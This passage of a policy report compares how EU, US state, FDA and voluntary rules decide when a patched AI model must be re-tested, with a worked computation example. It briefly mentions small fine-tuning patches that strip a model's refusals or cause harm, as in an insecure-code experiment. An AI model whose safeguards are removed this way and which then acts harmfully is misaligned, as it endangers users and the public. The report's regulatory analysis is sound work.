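The most powerful models face stricter rules because of "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm to the public. The Act presumes this risk for models whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) calls for evaluations throughout such a model's life and continuous checks that its safeguards work. Providers that sign the code send the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a model report that describes the risks and explains why they are acceptable.

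Providers must update the report if they have reason to believe that a change, such as further training that materially alters the model's capabilities, has materially undermined this justification. If they made the change deliberately, they must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before release. They must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and include a log of what changed and why. The public sees at most a summary of the reports.

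Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in another way that it does. According to the European Parliament, following the code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, whereas following an official standard would.

A company that modifies another company's model can become a provider if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* (2025). The Commission set an indicative threshold: the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's training computation, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's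 *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* reports. A company that crosses the threshold has duties only for its modification.

The rules are less clear below the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies become providers only in exceptional cases, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original computation. But Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) says that computation is only an indicative criterion and that other facts could show a significant change. A small patch that removed a powerful model's refusals might then count as significant, because it could raise the systemic risk. Orrick also notes that the guidelines don't specify whether several modifications should be counted together.

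### California and New York

No general US federal law requires a provider to re-test a patched AI model, although the government did use export controls against Claude Fable 5. Some states have their own rules. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the law firm ZwillGen, some of its duties apply to all frontier developers and others only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including compute used for any later fine-tuning.

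Under California's *SB 53*, according to the Legislature's analysis of the bill, a developer must publish a transparency report on its website before deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report covers basics such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. A developer can put all this in a model card. The law doesn't require tests of ordinary accuracy or bias, so a developer could comply without reporting that the new version gives worse medical answers.

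SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The law does not define "substantially modified", so each company sets its own threshold, but outsiders can read it and complain if the company ignores it.

A separate California law covers the data used to train generative AI models of any size. According to CalMatters, developers must post documentation about the training data before they make a system, or a substantial modification of one, available to Californians. This law defines a substantial modification as an update that materially changes a system's function or performance, and it expressly includes the results of fine-tuning. Developers could therefore have to publish a description of the training data for a small patch, but no test results.

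New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require developers to publish a report before deploying a substantially modified frontier model. The governor signed it in December 2025, and the legislature amended it in 2026 to follow California's law more closely. The main differences between the two laws are in other requirements, such as the deadline for reporting a serious safety incident, which is 72 hours in New York and usually 15 days in California.

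### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI as it does other devices. A manufacturer generally has to seek permission again if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. The review can take months, so a 2022 law lets the FDA approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, divides a predetermined change control plan into three parts. The manufacturer first describes each change it expects to make. It then writes a protocol that covers how it will collect data, retrain the model, measure performance and deliver the update to users. The protocol includes acceptance criteria, the results a change has to achieve. Finally, the manufacturer assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination.

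If a later patch fits the plan and meets the criteria, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. It records the results in its quality system, where FDA inspectors can see them, and tells users about the update. If the patch fails a criterion, the manufacturer should, under the guidance, record the failure and not release the change. A patch outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its approved plan loses the exemption from filing a new application.

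Of these regimes, this one comes closest to following the advice to set limits before seeing the results, and a regulator also checks the limits. It still depends on the protocol covering the right groups and faults. If a plan for repairing the X-ray model had called for tests only on children, the manufacturer could have followed it exactly and missed the harm to older patients.

### Voluntary standards and guidance

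The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework recommends that organisations include change management in their plans for monitoring a system after release. It also recommends regular tests of performance, security and bias, but does not set pass marks.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work, not how well a particular model performs. It requires the organisation to control planned changes and review the consequences of unintended ones. Outside auditors can certify that the organisation does so. Certification is voluntary, though a customer can demand it in a contract. It shows that the organisation has a process for changing its models, but a certified organisation can still release a bad patch.

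Under the UK government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, developers should treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security tests. They should also help customers assess changes, for example by offering early access. The code doesn't define "major". It concerns security, so a developer could follow it without checking for bias.

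M3AAWG, an industry association that fights online abuse, states in its *AI Model Lifecycle Security Best Common Practices* (2025) that developers "shall" protect model weights with a hash. They "should" number versions clearly, have a team attack the model, and test it in conditions close to production. The document is voluntary, but within it "shall" marks an absolute requirement and "should" allows exceptions, so it is stricter about identifying the file than about testing what the model does.

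### One patch under the different rules

Suppose a language model has 8 billion weights and its provider trained it on 15 trillion tokens. All the figures in this example are invented. The provider then fine-tunes every weight on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or 3 million tokens in all. A common estimate of the computation is

FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

The original training therefore took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP and the patch took about 1.4 × 10¹⁷, or one five-millionth as much.

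If the original provider makes the patch, EU law requires it to update anything in its documentation that is no longer correct. The model is well below the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, so the duty to send reports to the AI Office doesn't apply. The model is also far too small to be covered by California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. California's law on training data applies if the patch materially changes the model's performance. None of these rules clearly requires the provider to re-test the model for accuracy, bias and resistance to attack.

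For a frontier model, the answers would depend more on what the patch did. A developer in California would consult the criteria in its own safety framework. A developer that had signed the EU code would assess whether the patch had undermined its case that the risks were acceptable, which would require at least some test results.

**If another company makes the patch**, the threshold for becoming a provider of the model is a third of the computation used to train the original model, or 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Even if successive patches were counted together, the company would need about 1.7 million of this size to reach the threshold. The duties for general-purpose models would not apply to it unless the Commission found a significant change on other grounds.

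The company's use of the model may matter much more than the size of the patch. If it turns the model into a tool for ranking job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with the full set of duties from December 2027. If it instead buys a finished recruitment system and fine-tunes it, it replaces the seller as provider only if the patch is a substantial modification. The seller then has to supply documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out changing the system into a high-risk one. CERRE found no direct duty on the company to tell the seller about the patch, so the seller might first learn of it when the company asks for this help.

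**A manufacturer patches a medical device.** The patch to the X-ray model helped children but harmed patients over 80. Suppose the FDA had approved a plan for this kind of retraining, with the same limits as in the earlier example. The patch doesn't meet one of those limits, so the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Keeping the old version for older patients is a different change, and the manufacturer would have to check whether that change needs a new application.

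In the EU, medical device law already applies, and the manufacturer may need approval for the patch from the outside body that certified the device. From August 2028, the AI Act adds its own test of whether the patch is a substantial modification. A clear loss of accuracy for older patients would probably affect compliance and so make the patch a substantial modification, unless the patch was foreseen in the first assessment.

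### Thresholds by size and thresholds by effect

The Commission's computation threshold is practical because a company can calculate how much computation a patch will need before training starts, and a regulator can check the calculation. A small firm that adapts someone else's model can be fairly sure that it won't take on the duties of a large developer. A vague test could lead such firms to stop correcting faults.

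However, a computation threshold is a poor way to decide whether a patched model needs testing, though it is a reasonable way to decide who should do the paperwork required of a large developer. A patch can do great harm with little computation, as the insecure-code experiment showed, and a long training run could teach a model another language while leaving its safety much as it was.

A threshold based on effect is tied directly to the harm, but it is circular because the provider has to re-test the model to learn whether the law requires a re-test. It also rewards weak testing, since a provider whose test is too small to detect a loss can conclude that compliance is unaffected. The wording in Recital 128 avoids the circularity, because a provider can say that a patch *may* affect compliance without testing it. But nearly every weight patch would then meet the threshold, and CERRE warns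 that too broad a reading would discourage providers from improving their systems.

CERRE describes draft guidance for the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. For an update to ordinary software, the question is whether it opens new routes for attack or makes known risks more likely. A programmer can often answer this by reading the changed code, but that approach doesn't work well for changed weights.

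One solution would be to separate the duty to test from the duty to seek a new assessment. Every weight patch to a high-risk system would get a re-test with a minimum number of cases for each important group, and the results would decide whether the provider needed a full assessment. An inconclusive result would not count as a pass, which would remove the advantage of testing too little. This approach would cost more than a size threshold, and somebody would have to set the minimums, which the missing EU standards could do.

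Plans approved in advance, like the FDA's, also avoid arguments about whether a patch is large or important enough to require re-testing, because the provider and the regulator agree on the tests before the patch exists. But a provider can plan only for changes it expects, and urgent patches usually correct faults that nobody expected. A plan could cover a general kind of repair, such as fine-tuning to correct a reported fault, and commit the provider to running the full test suite each time. The regulator would then be approving repairs to unknown faults, so it would have to rely almost entirely on the quality of the tests.
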